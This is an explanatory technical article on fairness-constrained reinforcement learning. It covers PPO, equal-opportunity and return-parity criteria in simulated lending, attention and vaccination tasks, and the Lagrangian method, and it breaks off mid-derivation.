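# Fairness-constrained reinforcement learning: Lagrangian PPO, equal-opportunity objectives and their cost in return

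## Repeated decisions, return and group fairness

Fairness-constrained reinforcement learning methods train a program to make a long series of decisions about people, earning as much reward as possible while keeping the difference in how it treats two groups below a limit. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The fairness criteria come from work on single predictions, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Researchers combined these criteria with reinforcement learning because decisions about people tend to change those people's circumstances, which affects the next decision.

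The usual example is a lender whose applicants come from two groups. Each applicant has a credit score, and a higher score means a higher chance of repayment. Group 2 starts with lower scores on average than group 1. The lender sees each applicant's score and group, then grants or refuses the loan. A repaid loan earns interest, and a default loses the sum lent.

### Learning to lend for profit

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, which contains everything that affects what happens next. In lending, this is the current applicant's score and group, and the scores of everybody who may apply later. The lender normally sees only the current applicant. It takes an action $a_t$, granting or refusing the loan, and receives a reward $r_t$, the profit or loss. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities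 that depend on the old state and the action.

A policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In the methods at issue here it is a neural network, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects, on average, over an episode, which is one run of the process:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

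$\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over runs in which the policy $\pi$ makes the decisions. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A profit ten steps ahead is worth about 35% of the same profit today when $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 90% when $\gamma = 0.99$. A lender with a low $\gamma$ therefore has little reason to consider how its loans affect future applicants.

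To improve a policy, the program needs to know which of its actions were good ones. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. Suppose that from some state the lender can expect a discounted profit of 10 under its present policy, and 10.4 if it grants the loan on the table. The advantage of granting is then 0.4. Nobody hands the program these figures, so it trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return $V(s)$ that will follow from a state. The simplest estimate of the advantage compares the critic's prediction before the action with what the action brought plus the prediction afterwards:

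$$\hat{A}_t = r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Programs often blend such differences over several steps. A critic can also predict future cost instead of future reward, and several of the fairness methods depend on this.

The policy gradient turns advantages into a change of weights. Its usual form is

$$\hat{g}=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t\big]$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over a batch of recorded decisions. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the weights so that the recorded action becomes more probable. Multiplying it by the advantage makes good actions more likely and bad ones less so, in proportion to how good or bad they were.

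One batch of decisions is expensive to collect, so it is tempting to take many gradient steps on it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that doing this naively often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. Their remedy, proximal policy optimization or PPO, tracks a ratio $\rho_t(\theta)$ for each recorded action, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and maximises

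$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\kappa,\,1+\kappa)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\kappa$ and $1+\kappa$, where the clip width $\kappa$ is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy granted a loan with probability 0.50 and the loan turned out to have a positive advantage. The loan's contribution to the objective rises as the new policy raises that probability to 0.60, then stays flat. If the advantage is negative, the contribution rises as the probability falls to 0.40 and is flat below that.

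Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose the advantage is −1 and the new policy has raised the probability to 0.70, a ratio of 1.4. The clipped term is −1.2 and the unclipped term is −1.4. Taking the smaller term keeps the full penalty, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the result as a pessimistic lower bound, because the objective leaves out the gains from extreme changes but includes the losses.

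Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with a clipping width of $\kappa = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty. Widths of 0.1 and 0.3 gave 0.76 and 0.70, so the exact width mattered far less than whether clipping was used. PPO is useful for fairness work because the advantage enters its objective as a plain number, so anything that changes the advantage changes what the policy learns.

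### Three definitions of fairness for one decision

A lender trained only on profit will treat groups 1 and 2 in whatever way is most profitable, and we need a measure to judge whether that treatment is fair. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and we know who would repay if given one.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 40 |
| Would repay, and accepted | 60 | 30 |
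| Would default | 20 | 60 |
| Would default, and accepted | 5 | 6 |

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates. The lender accepts 65 of 100 people in group 1 and 36 of 100 in group 2, so it misses demographic parity by 29 percentage points.

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, the true positive rate being the share of people who would repay that the lender accepts. It is 60/80 in group 1 and 30/40 in group 2. Both are 75%, and the lender meets the criterion exactly. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}=1$ for acceptance, $Y=1$ for repayment and $G$ for the group,

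$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,\,G=1)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,\,G=2)$$

Equalized odds also requires equal acceptance rates across groups among people who would default. The lender accepts 5 of the 20 in group 1 (25%) and 6 of the 60 in group 2 (10%), so it fails equalized odds with a gap of 15 percentage points.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds as alternatives to demographic parity. They objected that even perfect predictions can violate demographic parity. In the table, a lender with perfect foresight would accept exactly the people who will repay, 80 in group 1 and 40 in group 2, and would miss parity by 40 percentage points. To reach parity while keeping its 65 acceptances in group 1, the lender in the table must accept 65 people in group 2, at least 25 of whom will default. Perfect foresight always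 satisfies equal opportunity, so a lender that predicts better gives up less to meet the criterion.

Hardt and colleagues also compared a lender's profit under the three criteria, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and assuming that the lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. With a separate threshold for each racial group, chosen to maximize profit under each constraint, the lender kept 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equalized odds is costly because the lender must classify every group as poorly as the one it predicts worst. The ranking of the criteria is more reliable than the percentages, because "default" here meant being 90 days late on any account, which is far more common than default on a new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose this definition because it highlights the differences.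 The calculation also assumes that the lender knows the score distributions and decides only once, and that nobody's score changes afterwards.

### What today's loans do to tomorrow's applicants

In reality a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score and a default lowers it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out the consequences for one round of lending. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a person with score $x$ repays. The lender's expected profit on the loan and the expected change in the borrower's score are

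$$u(x)=u_+\,p(x)+u_-\,(1-p(x)),\qquad \Delta(x)=c_+\,p(x)+c_-\,(1-p(x))$$

where $u_+$ and $c_+$ are the gains from repayment and $u_-$ and $c_-$, both negative, are the losses from default. Adding up $\Delta(x)$ over the accepted members of a group and dividing by the group's size gives the change in its mean score.

In an invented example, a lender gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 80%. A borrower's score rises by 1 point on repayment and falls by 2 on default, so the borrower breaks even at about 67%. A lender that cares only about profit lends above 80%, and each of those loans raises the borrower's score on average. Loans to people between 67% and 80% would also raise scores on average, but would lose the lender money. Below 67%, a loan lowers the borrower's score on average, by half a point for someone with a 50% chance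 of repaying.

Equal opportunity requires the lender to have the same true positive rate in both groups. Most of the people in group 1 who would repay have high scores, and the lender accepts nearly all of them. In group 2 the people who would repay are spread over lower scores, mixed in with many who would not. The lender can equalise the rates by turning away good customers in group 1 or by lowering the threshold for group 2. If group 2 is a small part of the market, lowering its threshold loses less profit, and the threshold can fall past the point at which loans help. Liu and colleagues proved that for a small enough group, both equal opportunity and demographic parity can expand lending so far that the group's average score falls. The unconstrained lender never causes such a fall if a default hurts the lender relatively more than the borrower, as the numbers above assume.

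This result shows only that harm is possible. In the same model, either criterion can also leave scores unchanged or improve them, depending on the score distributions and group sizes. In some settings equal opportunity helps while demographic parity harms, and in others the reverse is true. Equal opportunity can also lead to fewer loans for group 2 than unconstrained profit-seeking would, if group 2 already had the higher true positive rate. When the lender underestimates how well group 2 repays, which is one of the more common reasons for wanting a constraint, the constraint helps in a wider range of cases.

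Liu and colleagues modelled only one round of lending. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues extended the model by simulating repeated rounds, comparing a profit-maximising lender with one that equalised true positive rates at every step. Srinivasan, one of D'Amour's co-authors, reports in *ML-fairness-gym* (2020) that the equal-opportunity lender lent too freely to group 2, whose scores dropped, leaving a wider credit gap than under the profit-maximiser. Group 2 also received many more loans, so whether it was worse off depends on whether one judges by scores or loans, and the simulation cannot show which is the right measure. Equalising true positive rates at each step also did not equalise them over the whole run.

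A lasting gap can also come from lending too little. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) models a population whose members apply less often once the lender keeps refusing their group. The equal-opportunity lender, judged on its true positive rates to date, met the criterion early. After that, the constraint no longer affected its decisions and it behaved like a profit-maximiser. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the constraint was instead on the groups' average wealth, nearly everyone received a loan. Palit and colleagues present this as the same delayed impact that Liu and colleagues described, but the mechanism must be different, because in this simulator a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so lending too much cannot make anyone poorer. The harm comes from refusing loans, and a measure based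 only on decisions misses it once the rates match.

### The constrained problem

If a rule that is fair at each step can go wrong over many steps, the natural response is to put fairness into the long-run problem itself. The constrained MDP does this. Besides the reward, each step now produces a cost $c_t$, here a measure of unfairness, and the task is to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

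The number $\varepsilon$ is the budget, the largest unfairness the constraint allows. The limit applies to the discounted total, averaged over runs, so a policy can be more unfair in some periods if it is less unfair in others. If the budget is large enough, the solution is the profit-maximising policy. Shrinking the budget rules out some policies, so the best attainable return can only fall or stay the same, and any fall is the true loss in return due to the fairness constraint in that environment. But trained networks seldom reach the best attainable return, so a constrained lender sometimes earns more than an unconstrained one in experiments.

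Linear programming solves the constrained MDP when the states are few and the transition probabilities are known, as Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*. With neural networks and unknown dynamics, neither the objective nor the constraint is convex, so training may settle on a policy far from the best one. Equal opportunity adds another difficulty because it compares true positive rates, which are ratios. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) note in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* that a gap between ratios of long-run totals is not a sum of costs over time, so the standard techniques do not apply to it directly.

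### The three simulated tasks

To experiment on real borrowers, researchers would have to deploy lending rules they expect to do harm, so they test their methods in simulation. Much of the field reuses the same three tasks, all of which have ties to ML-fairness-gym, an open-source toolkit from Google. Its developers warned, according to VentureBeat, that the best policies in the simulator will not necessarily carry over to the real world. *FairSense* (2025), a paper on simulating long-term fairness, argues that simulation results in general are only as valid as the model of the environment. The task rules below are those of Yu and colleagues, who trained PPO on all three tasks.

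In the lending task, each applicant has a credit score from 1 to 7 and belongs to one of two equally likely groups. The probability of repayment is a fixed function of the score, hidden from the policy. The reward is the change in the bank's cash. Repayments and defaults shift the score distributions from which later applicants are drawn. The fairness measure is the absolute difference between the two groups' true positive rates, computed from the record so far. Computing it requires knowing which refused applicants would have repaid, information that is available in the simulator but not to a real lender.

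In the attention task, an inspector with limited time monitors $K$ sites. At each step, the policy distributes $N$ units of attention among them. The number of incidents at site $k$ follows a Poisson distribution with rate $R_k$. Each unit of attention discovers one incident at its site, up to the number that occurred. Each unit also lowers the site's rate by a fixed amount $d$, while the rate at a site with no attention rises by $d$. The reward is the number of incidents discovered minus a weight, 0.25 in these experiments, for each incident missed. A site's discovery ratio is the total number of incidents discovered there over time divided by the total number that occurred, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The fairness measure is the largest difference in this ratio between any two sites. In the basic version, six units cover five sites and $d$ is 0.1. A harder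 version has ten sites, and the policy can no longer lower every rate at once.

The vaccination task comes from Atwood, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Fair treatment allocations in social networks*. People are nodes in a network of contacts, and each is susceptible, infected or recovered. A susceptible person with $m$ infected neighbours catches the disease at the next step with probability

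$$1-(1-\tau)^m$$

where $\tau$ is the chance of transmission from a single neighbour. With $\tau = 0.5$, the value Yu and colleagues used, two infected neighbours mean a 75% risk. An infected person recovers with a fixed probability at each step. Yu and colleagues set it at 0.005, so only about one in ten would recover over an episode of 20 steps, and vaccination does most of the work. The policy has one dose per step, which moves a susceptible person straight to the recovered state and does nothing for anyone else. The network is the Karate Club graph, a record of the friendships among 34 members of a real club that later split in two. The reward is the share of people not infected.

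The fairness measure for vaccination divides the doses given to a community by its new infections plus one, again totalled over time, and takes the difference between the club's two communities. As written, it counts doses and not protection, so a policy could narrow the gap by giving useless doses to people already infected. Atwood and colleagues studied the burden of disease itself and showed that it sometimes cannot be made equal. In a chain of eleven people with a single dose to give before the first infection, no strategy, even a random one, gives everyone the same expected burden. If the dose can be held until the first person falls ill, a strategy that equalises the burden exists, but the average burden is higher than under the best unconstrained strategy.

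## Equal opportunity as a constraint over time

A constrained MDP requires a cost at every step, but equal opportunity does not define one. It compares the true positive rates of two groups, and over a long series of loans there are several ways to compute those rates and combine the differences between them. Two research teams can therefore both train a lending policy for equal opportunity and each produce one that fails the other's test.

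Here, a qualified applicant is one who would repay. At step $t$, $n_{g,t}$ qualified people from group $g$ apply and the lender accepts $m_{g,t}$ of them, so the group's true positive rate at that step is $m_{g,t}/n_{g,t}$.

### From one step to many

The most literal extension imposes the one-shot criterion at every step. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, require

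$$P(a_t=1\mid y_t=1,\,G=1)=P(a_t=1\mid y_t=1,\,G=2)\quad\text{for every } t$$

where $a_t=1$ means acceptance and $y_t=1$ means that the person is qualified at that step. These are probabilities for a random member of each group, so they exist even at a step when nobody from group 2 happens to apply. With some tolerance the condition becomes $|\Delta_t|\le\varepsilon$ for every $t$, where $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the two rates. Recent work still uses this form, for instance Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, although by their account most earlier papers limit a total over time instead.

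One such total is the sum of the per-step gaps. Yin, Raab and colleagues, in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, square the gap at each of $H$ steps and limit the expected sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Delta_t^2\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

Their example uses acceptance rates, but true positive rates fit the same formula. Because the gaps are squared, a gap of 30 percentage points at one step uses as much of the budget as gaps of 10 points at nine steps. The lender may also allow a large gap early on if that leads to a population in which later gaps are small. Yin and colleagues want to allow this because chasing short-term fairness can widen the underlying differences between groups, which then require ever larger corrections. In their model, the state is the whole population and the action is a lending rule for everybody, so $\Delta_t^2$ is an ordinary cost that depends on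 state and action. A lender that sees one applicant at a time cannot compute this cost from what it sees.

Return parity compares totals instead of gaps. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, give each group its own MDP. The two MDPs share their states and actions but may differ in starting points, dynamics and rewards. The condition is

$$|J_1(\pi_1)-J_2(\pi_2)|\le\varepsilon$$

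where $J_g$ is the expected discounted reward for a member of group $g$. Its meaning depends entirely on the reward. Chi and colleagues suggest users' satisfaction for a recommender system and, for predictive policing, the ratio of discovered to predicted crimes. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey, put return parity and the summed gaps in one family, but the two can disagree. Squared gaps only ever add up, whereas under return parity a group that is behind early can make up for it by being ahead later.

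In the lending task, the constraint applies to the running gap in the record to date:

$$\bar\Delta_t=\left|\frac{\sum_{i\le t} m_{1,i}}{\sum_{i\le t} n_{1,i}}-\frac{\sum_{i\le t} m_{2,i}}{\sum_{i\le t} n_{2,i}}\right|\le\varepsilon$$

Yu and colleagues treat this gap as a function of the current state. Xu and colleagues object that it depends on the whole history of decisions, and they are right if the state holds only scores and groups. Adding the four running totals to the state would fix this but make the state larger. The running gap also responds more slowly to new decisions as the totals grow. Suppose a lender has accepted 750 of 1,000 qualified applicants in each group, the limit on the gap is 5 percentage points, and group 1's rate stays the same. The lender could then refuse the next 71 qualified applicants from group 2 without breaking the limit.

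Xu and colleagues themselves add up first and divide afterwards, and they do so in expectation:

$$\left|\frac{M_1(\pi)}{N_1(\pi)}-\frac{M_2(\pi)}{N_2(\pi)}\right|\le\varepsilon,\qquad M_g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t m_{g,t}\Big],\quad N_g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t n_{g,t}\Big]$$

The ratio $M_g/N_g$ is called the Long-term Benefit Rate of group $g$, where $M_g$ is the group's supply and $N_g$ is its demand. With a single step, it is the true positive rate. Other choices of supply and demand give other criteria. Demographic parity uses acceptances divided by applicants, and the attention task uses discovered incidents divided by all incidents. With more than two groups, the constraint applies to the difference between the highest and lowest rates.

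### Two steps of lending

Xu and colleagues argue for their measure with an example in which a bank makes two rounds of decisions. It counts all applicants, but if we assume that every applicant would repay, it becomes an example about true positive rates.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 accepted | 0 of 1 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 101 |
| Group 2 accepted | 0 of 100 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 101 |

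The bank refuses everybody at step 1 and accepts everybody at step 2, so the two groups' acceptance rates are equal at each step. But over both steps combined, 99% of group 1 and 1% of group 2 get a loan.

In an altered schedule (B), group 2 still gets a single loan, but it goes to one of the 100 people who applied at step 1, and the lone applicant at step 2 is refused. The scores below are for the original schedule (A) and for B, without discounting.

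| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap at any step | 0 | 100 points |
| Sum of squared gaps | 0 | 1.0001 |
| Return parity, with the per-step rate as reward | 0 | 0.99 |
| Return parity, with the number of loans as reward | 99 | 99 |
| Running gap after step 1, then step 2 | 0, then 98 points | 1 point, then 98 points |
| Difference in Long-term Benefit Rate | 98 points | 98 points |

Group 2 fares equally badly under both schedules, but every measure built from per-step rates gives A a perfect score and B a terrible one, because one loan to group 2 changes the rate by 0.01 at step 1 and by 1 at step 2. A bank that minimises such a measure therefore has an incentive to lend to group 2 when few of the group's members apply. Xu and colleagues call this temporal discrimination.

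They also write that their own measure does not distinguish a loan at the first step from one at the second. This is true only without discounting. With $\gamma=0.9$, group 2's rate is 0.9/100.9 under schedule A and 1/100.9 under schedule B, because a later loan adds less to the numerator. The advantage of early loans is small here but grows with the length of the episode.

Averaging over runs can also hide unfairness within each run. For example, a lender might toss a coin before the first applicant arrives, then accept every qualified applicant from the winning group and no one else. If the groups are otherwise alike, each has a Long-term Benefit Rate of 50%, so the measured difference is zero. In each run, however, one group gets all the loans and the running gap is 100 percentage points.

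### Is the timing the lender's doing?

A defender of per-step equality can answer that the bank in schedule A treated nobody differently because of their group, since all qualified applicants at each step got the same decision. Group 2 has the worse total because most of its members applied when the bank was making no loans, perhaps because it had run out of money. Equalising the totals would also require unequal treatment, unless the bank refused everybody again at step 2. After step 1, group 2 can receive at most 1 loan for its 101 qualified applicants, so the bank would have to refuse 99 of the 100 qualified applicants from group 1 at step 2.

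A lender can also discriminate every year and still produce equal totals. Suppose equal numbers of qualified people from each group apply every year, and the lender approves only those from group 1 in odd years and only those from group 2 in even years. Over an even number of years, without discounting, each group's approval rate is 50%, but a person refused in the first year doesn't benefit when someone else in their group gets a loan in the second.

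The strength of this defence depends on what controls the timing. If the bank's funds ran out for outside reasons, per-step equality seems the fairer test. But a policy trained for profit may have caused the refusals at step 1. Under a per-step constraint, it can learn to stop lending whenever group 2 applies in large numbers, and the per-step gaps will stay at zero. Long-run totals are a better safeguard against this risk, which is real because reinforcement learning is designed to exploit timing.

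Deng and colleagues defend per-step constraints on different grounds. The evidence against such constraints comes largely from lenders that maximise immediate profit. Zhang (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-Term Qualification?*, found that static constraints can promote equality or worsen disparity, depending on what drives changes in people's qualifications. Deng and colleagues keep the constraint at each step but let the lender maximise its long-run return. Such a lender can steer the population towards a state in which, according to Valdrighi and colleagues, fairness may reduce reward less. Deng and colleagues concede that the lender still has no reason to care how borrowers fare, and they attribute this to the mismatch between the institution's reward and the well-being of the groups.

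### Why a ratio is hard to constrain

Standard methods for constrained MDPs rest on the Bellman equation, which for a cost $c_t$ is

$$V_c(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c_t+\gamma V_c(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s\big]$$

The expected future cost is the cost at the current step plus the discounted expected cost from the next step onwards, so a critic can learn long-run costs from single steps. The totals $M_g$ and $N_g$ satisfy equations of this kind, but their ratio does not.

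A group's overall acceptance rate depends on the number of qualified applicants already decided and still to come, as well as on the acceptance rate for each set. Suppose the lender has so far accepted 1 of 2 qualified applicants from a group and will accept 90% of those still to come. If 10 are still to come, the overall rate will be 10 of 12, or 83%. If 100 are still to come, it will be 91 of 102, or 89%.

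The policy affects $N_g$, because loans change credit scores, which determine how many later applicants are qualified. This feedback makes lending a reinforcement learning problem, but it also means that crediting the lender with $1/N_g$ for each qualified person it accepts doesn't turn the ratio into a sum. That would work if $N_g$ were a constant, since dividing a sum by a constant leaves a sum.

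Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, get a fixed denominator by deciding who is qualified at the start. They give each individual a reward $w_t$ of their own, separate from the bank's profit, such as 1 for receiving a loan. Equal opportunity then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t w_t\,\Big|\,G=1,\,y_0=1\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t w_t\,\Big|\,G=2,\,y_0=1\Big]$$

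The policy cannot change who was qualified at step 0, so each side of the constraint is an ordinary expected sum. With finitely many states, known dynamics and fixed group membership, linear programming finds the best fair policy exactly. But someone who becomes creditworthy in the second year never counts as qualified, while someone whose finances have collapsed since the start still does. In a process meant to run for years, this removes much of the protection the constraint was meant to provide.

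Deng and colleagues let qualifications change and accept harder mathematics in return. Write $P_g$ for probabilities within group $g$. Multiplying out the denominators of the two rates gives

$$P_1(a_t=1,\,y_t=1)\,P_2(y_t=1)=P_2(a_t=1,\,y_t=1)\,P_1(y_t=1)$$

From the second step onwards, all four probabilities depend on the policy, so the constraint contains products of unknowns. These products are one reason the problem becomes a quadratically constrained program. Such programs are NP-hard in general, and Deng and colleagues solve a relaxed version. Xu and colleagues instead differentiate the ratio with the quotient rule and base their PPO variant, ELBERT-PO, on that derivative.

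### Fixing the target rate in advance

There is a simpler way to recover a sum, which is to choose a target true positive rate $c$ before training and hold both groups close to it. The upper side of the requirement for group $g$ is $M_g/N_g\le c+\varepsilon/2$. Since $N_g$ is positive, we can multiply by it without reversing the inequality, which gives $M_g-(c+\varepsilon/2)N_g\le 0$. Written out step by step, this is

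$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(m_{g,t}-(c+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2})\,n_{g,t}\big)\Big]\le 0$$

and the lower side is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big((c-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2})\,n_{g,t}-m_{g,t}\big)\Big]\le 0$$

Both are ordinary constrained-MDP constraints with a budget of zero, and there are four of them for two groups. If all four hold, the two groups' rates lie in the same band of width $\varepsilon$, so they differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

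With $c=0.75$ and $\varepsilon=0.10$, the lender may accept between 70% and 80% of qualified applicants. For the upper limit, accepting a qualified applicant adds 0.20 to the cost and refusing one subtracts 0.80, so the total is zero when the lender accepts 80 out of 100. For the lower limit, refusing a qualified applicant adds 0.70 and accepting one subtracts 0.30, so the total is zero at 70 out of 100. Unqualified applicants add nothing to either cost, whether accepted or refused. Like the running gap, these costs depend on refused applicants' outcomes, which can be observed only in a simulator.

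These constraints measure a violation as a number of people. A group whose rate is 10 percentage points outside the band has a violation of 100 if $N_g$ is 1,000, but only 2 if $N_g$ is 20. The constraints permit the same policies as before, but a training method that responds to the size of a violation will respond weakly when the group is small.

The larger sacrifice is the lender's freedom to choose its level of lending. A lender that accepts 90% of qualified applicants in one group and 88% in the other has a gap of only 2 points, but it breaks the upper constraint for both groups. To comply, it would have to reject more qualified applicants without making the rates more equal. A lender with rates of 60% and 62% has the same gap and breaks the lower constraint. If $c$ is badly chosen, most of the loss of return may come from meeting the target rate, with very little due to fairness.

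Trying several targets $c$ recovers most of what a single target loses. Any policy with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ satisfies the band constraints when $c$ is the midpoint of its two rates. With targets spaced $h$ apart, the search covers every policy whose gap is at most $\varepsilon-h$. For an allowed gap of 10 points and a spacing of 2 points, it covers all gaps up to 8 points but needs about 50 training runs to span 0 to 100%. A lender that knows roughly which rates are profitable needs far fewer runs.

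If $c$ is learned during training, the original difficulty returns, because $c$ multiplies $N_g$ and both are then unknown. The linear program of Wen and colleagues also leaves the common level free, but that level stands alone on one side of an equation and isn't multiplied by anything. Another option is to drop the upper constraints and keep only a floor, so that meeting the constraint never requires refusing a good customer. A floor of 90% for both groups limits the gap to 10 percentage points, while a floor of 60% allows a gap of up to 40.

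### Equal returns in place of equal rates

Return parity avoids the ratio problem because it compares two ordinary expected sums. Whether it can replace equal opportunity depends on the reward.

Let the reward be the number of qualified people accepted. The lender in the earlier table of 200 applicants accepted 60 of 80 qualified applicants in group 1 and 30 of 40 in group 2, so it meets equal opportunity exactly but misses return parity by 30 loans. If it accepted 40 qualified people from each group, it would meet return parity, but its true positive rates would be 50% and 100%. The two criteria agree only if the expected number of qualified applicants, $N_g$, is the same in both groups. People often want a fairness constraint because $N_g$ differs between groups.

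Profit is an even worse choice of reward. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 4, the same lender makes 40 from group 1 and 6 from group 2. It could cut the difference from 34 to 2 by making eight more loans that default in group 1, which would not change either group's true positive rate or benefit anyone in group 2. Using each step's true positive rate as the reward would hide the 98-point difference in schedule A, because both groups would have a return of 0 + 1, even though this reward looks closer to equal opportunity.

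Exact return parity can also be impossible. Chi and colleagues prove this with two states that nobody can leave, one with a steady reward and the other with none. If group 1 starts in the rewarding state and group 2 in the other, no policy can make the groups' returns equal. Equal opportunity, however, is always attainable. For example, a lender that accepts each applicant with probability 0.5, regardless of score, has a true positive rate of 50% in both groups, though it may lose a lot of money.

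Chi and colleagues also prove a bound that separates the possible sources of a return gap:

$$|J_1-J_2|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(\text{reward difference}+R\cdot\text{policy difference}+\text{state difference}\big)$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward, and the state difference measures how much the two groups differ in the states they pass through over time. If the rewards and the policy are the same for both groups, only the state difference remains. A lender that ignores group membership can therefore still produce unequal returns as long as group 2 has lower scores. Return parity suits a recommender system better, because users want satisfaction from it and don't have to qualify first.

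### Measuring qualifications themselves

A true positive rate can improve while a group becomes poorer. In the same table, the lender accepts 30 of group 2's 40 qualified members. If the 10 it refuses become unable to repay, they no longer count as qualified, and the rate rises from 75% to 100% without any new loans. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure constrains this ratio but not the demand, meaning the number of qualified applicants, and they suggest adding a term to the objective that keeps that number from falling too low.

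Other researchers make qualifications the object of the constraint. Qualification parity, one of the criteria that Valdrighi and colleagues consider, requires the share of people who would repay to be equal across groups:

$$P(y_t=1\mid G=1)=P(y_t=1\mid G=2)$$

No single decision can equalize qualifications between groups, because qualifications change only as people's circumstances do. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, measure the difference between groups in average expected qualification gain, rather than in qualification level. They split this difference into a direct effect of the policy, a delayed effect and a spurious effect, and balance reducing it against keeping the decisions themselves fair.

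Effort-based criteria concern the applicants a lender refuses. Gohar and colleagues describe one called equal improvability, under which the same share of refused applicants in each group must be able to qualify with limited effort. If the lender accepts scores of 5 and above, and applicants can gain at most one point, then the share of refused applicants with a score of 4 must be equal in both groups. In the lending task, where group 2's scores are lower, a single threshold will often fail this test. Effort-based criteria cover only one step ahead, so a lender can satisfy them today and still widen the gap between the groups over the following years.

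## Lagrangian PPO step by step

PPO maximises a single number, so it has no built-in way to enforce a limit on unfairness. Lagrangian PPO turns the limit into a penalty by training the policy to maximise the return minus a multiplier λ times the unfairness. It adjusts λ until the policy just meets the limit.

### Turning a limit into a price

Let $C(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of the costs $c_t$. The task is to maximise the return $J(\pi)$ subject to $C(\pi)\le\varepsilon$, and the Lagrangian of this problem is

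$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-\varepsilon\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The Lagrangian falls by the multiplier λ for each unit by which a policy exceeds the budget ε, and rises by λ for each unit by which it stays below. Since λε does not depend on the policy, maximising the Lagrangian at a fixed λ is the same as maximising $J-\lambda C$, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with $r_t-\lambda c_t$ as the reward.

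A fairness limit usually applies to an absolute gap. Let $D$ be group 1's true positive rate minus group 2's. The limit $|D|\le\varepsilon$ splits into $D\le\varepsilon$ and $-D\le\varepsilon$, each with its own multiplier:

$$\mathcal{L}=J-\lambda_+\,(D-\varepsilon)-\lambda_-\,(-D-\varepsilon)$$

Using two one-sided constraints avoids the absolute value, which has no slope at zero and would stop the constraint from being a sum of costs. Only the difference $\lambda_+-\lambda_-$ affects the policy, penalising a lead for group 1 when it is positive and a lead for group 2 when it is negative. If the budget is above zero, $D$ cannot be at both limits at once, so at least one multiplier is zero at the solution.

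Here is a small invented case that we can solve by hand. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of qualified applicants that a lender accepts in groups 1 and 2, and let its return be

$$10a-5a^2+4b-5b^2$$

Within each group, each additional loan earns less than the one before. Without a constraint, the lender chooses $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, which gives a return of 5.8 and a gap of 60 percentage points.

Now set the budget at 0.1. Group 1 is ahead, so only the limit $a-b\le 0.1$ matters. Setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian to zero gives

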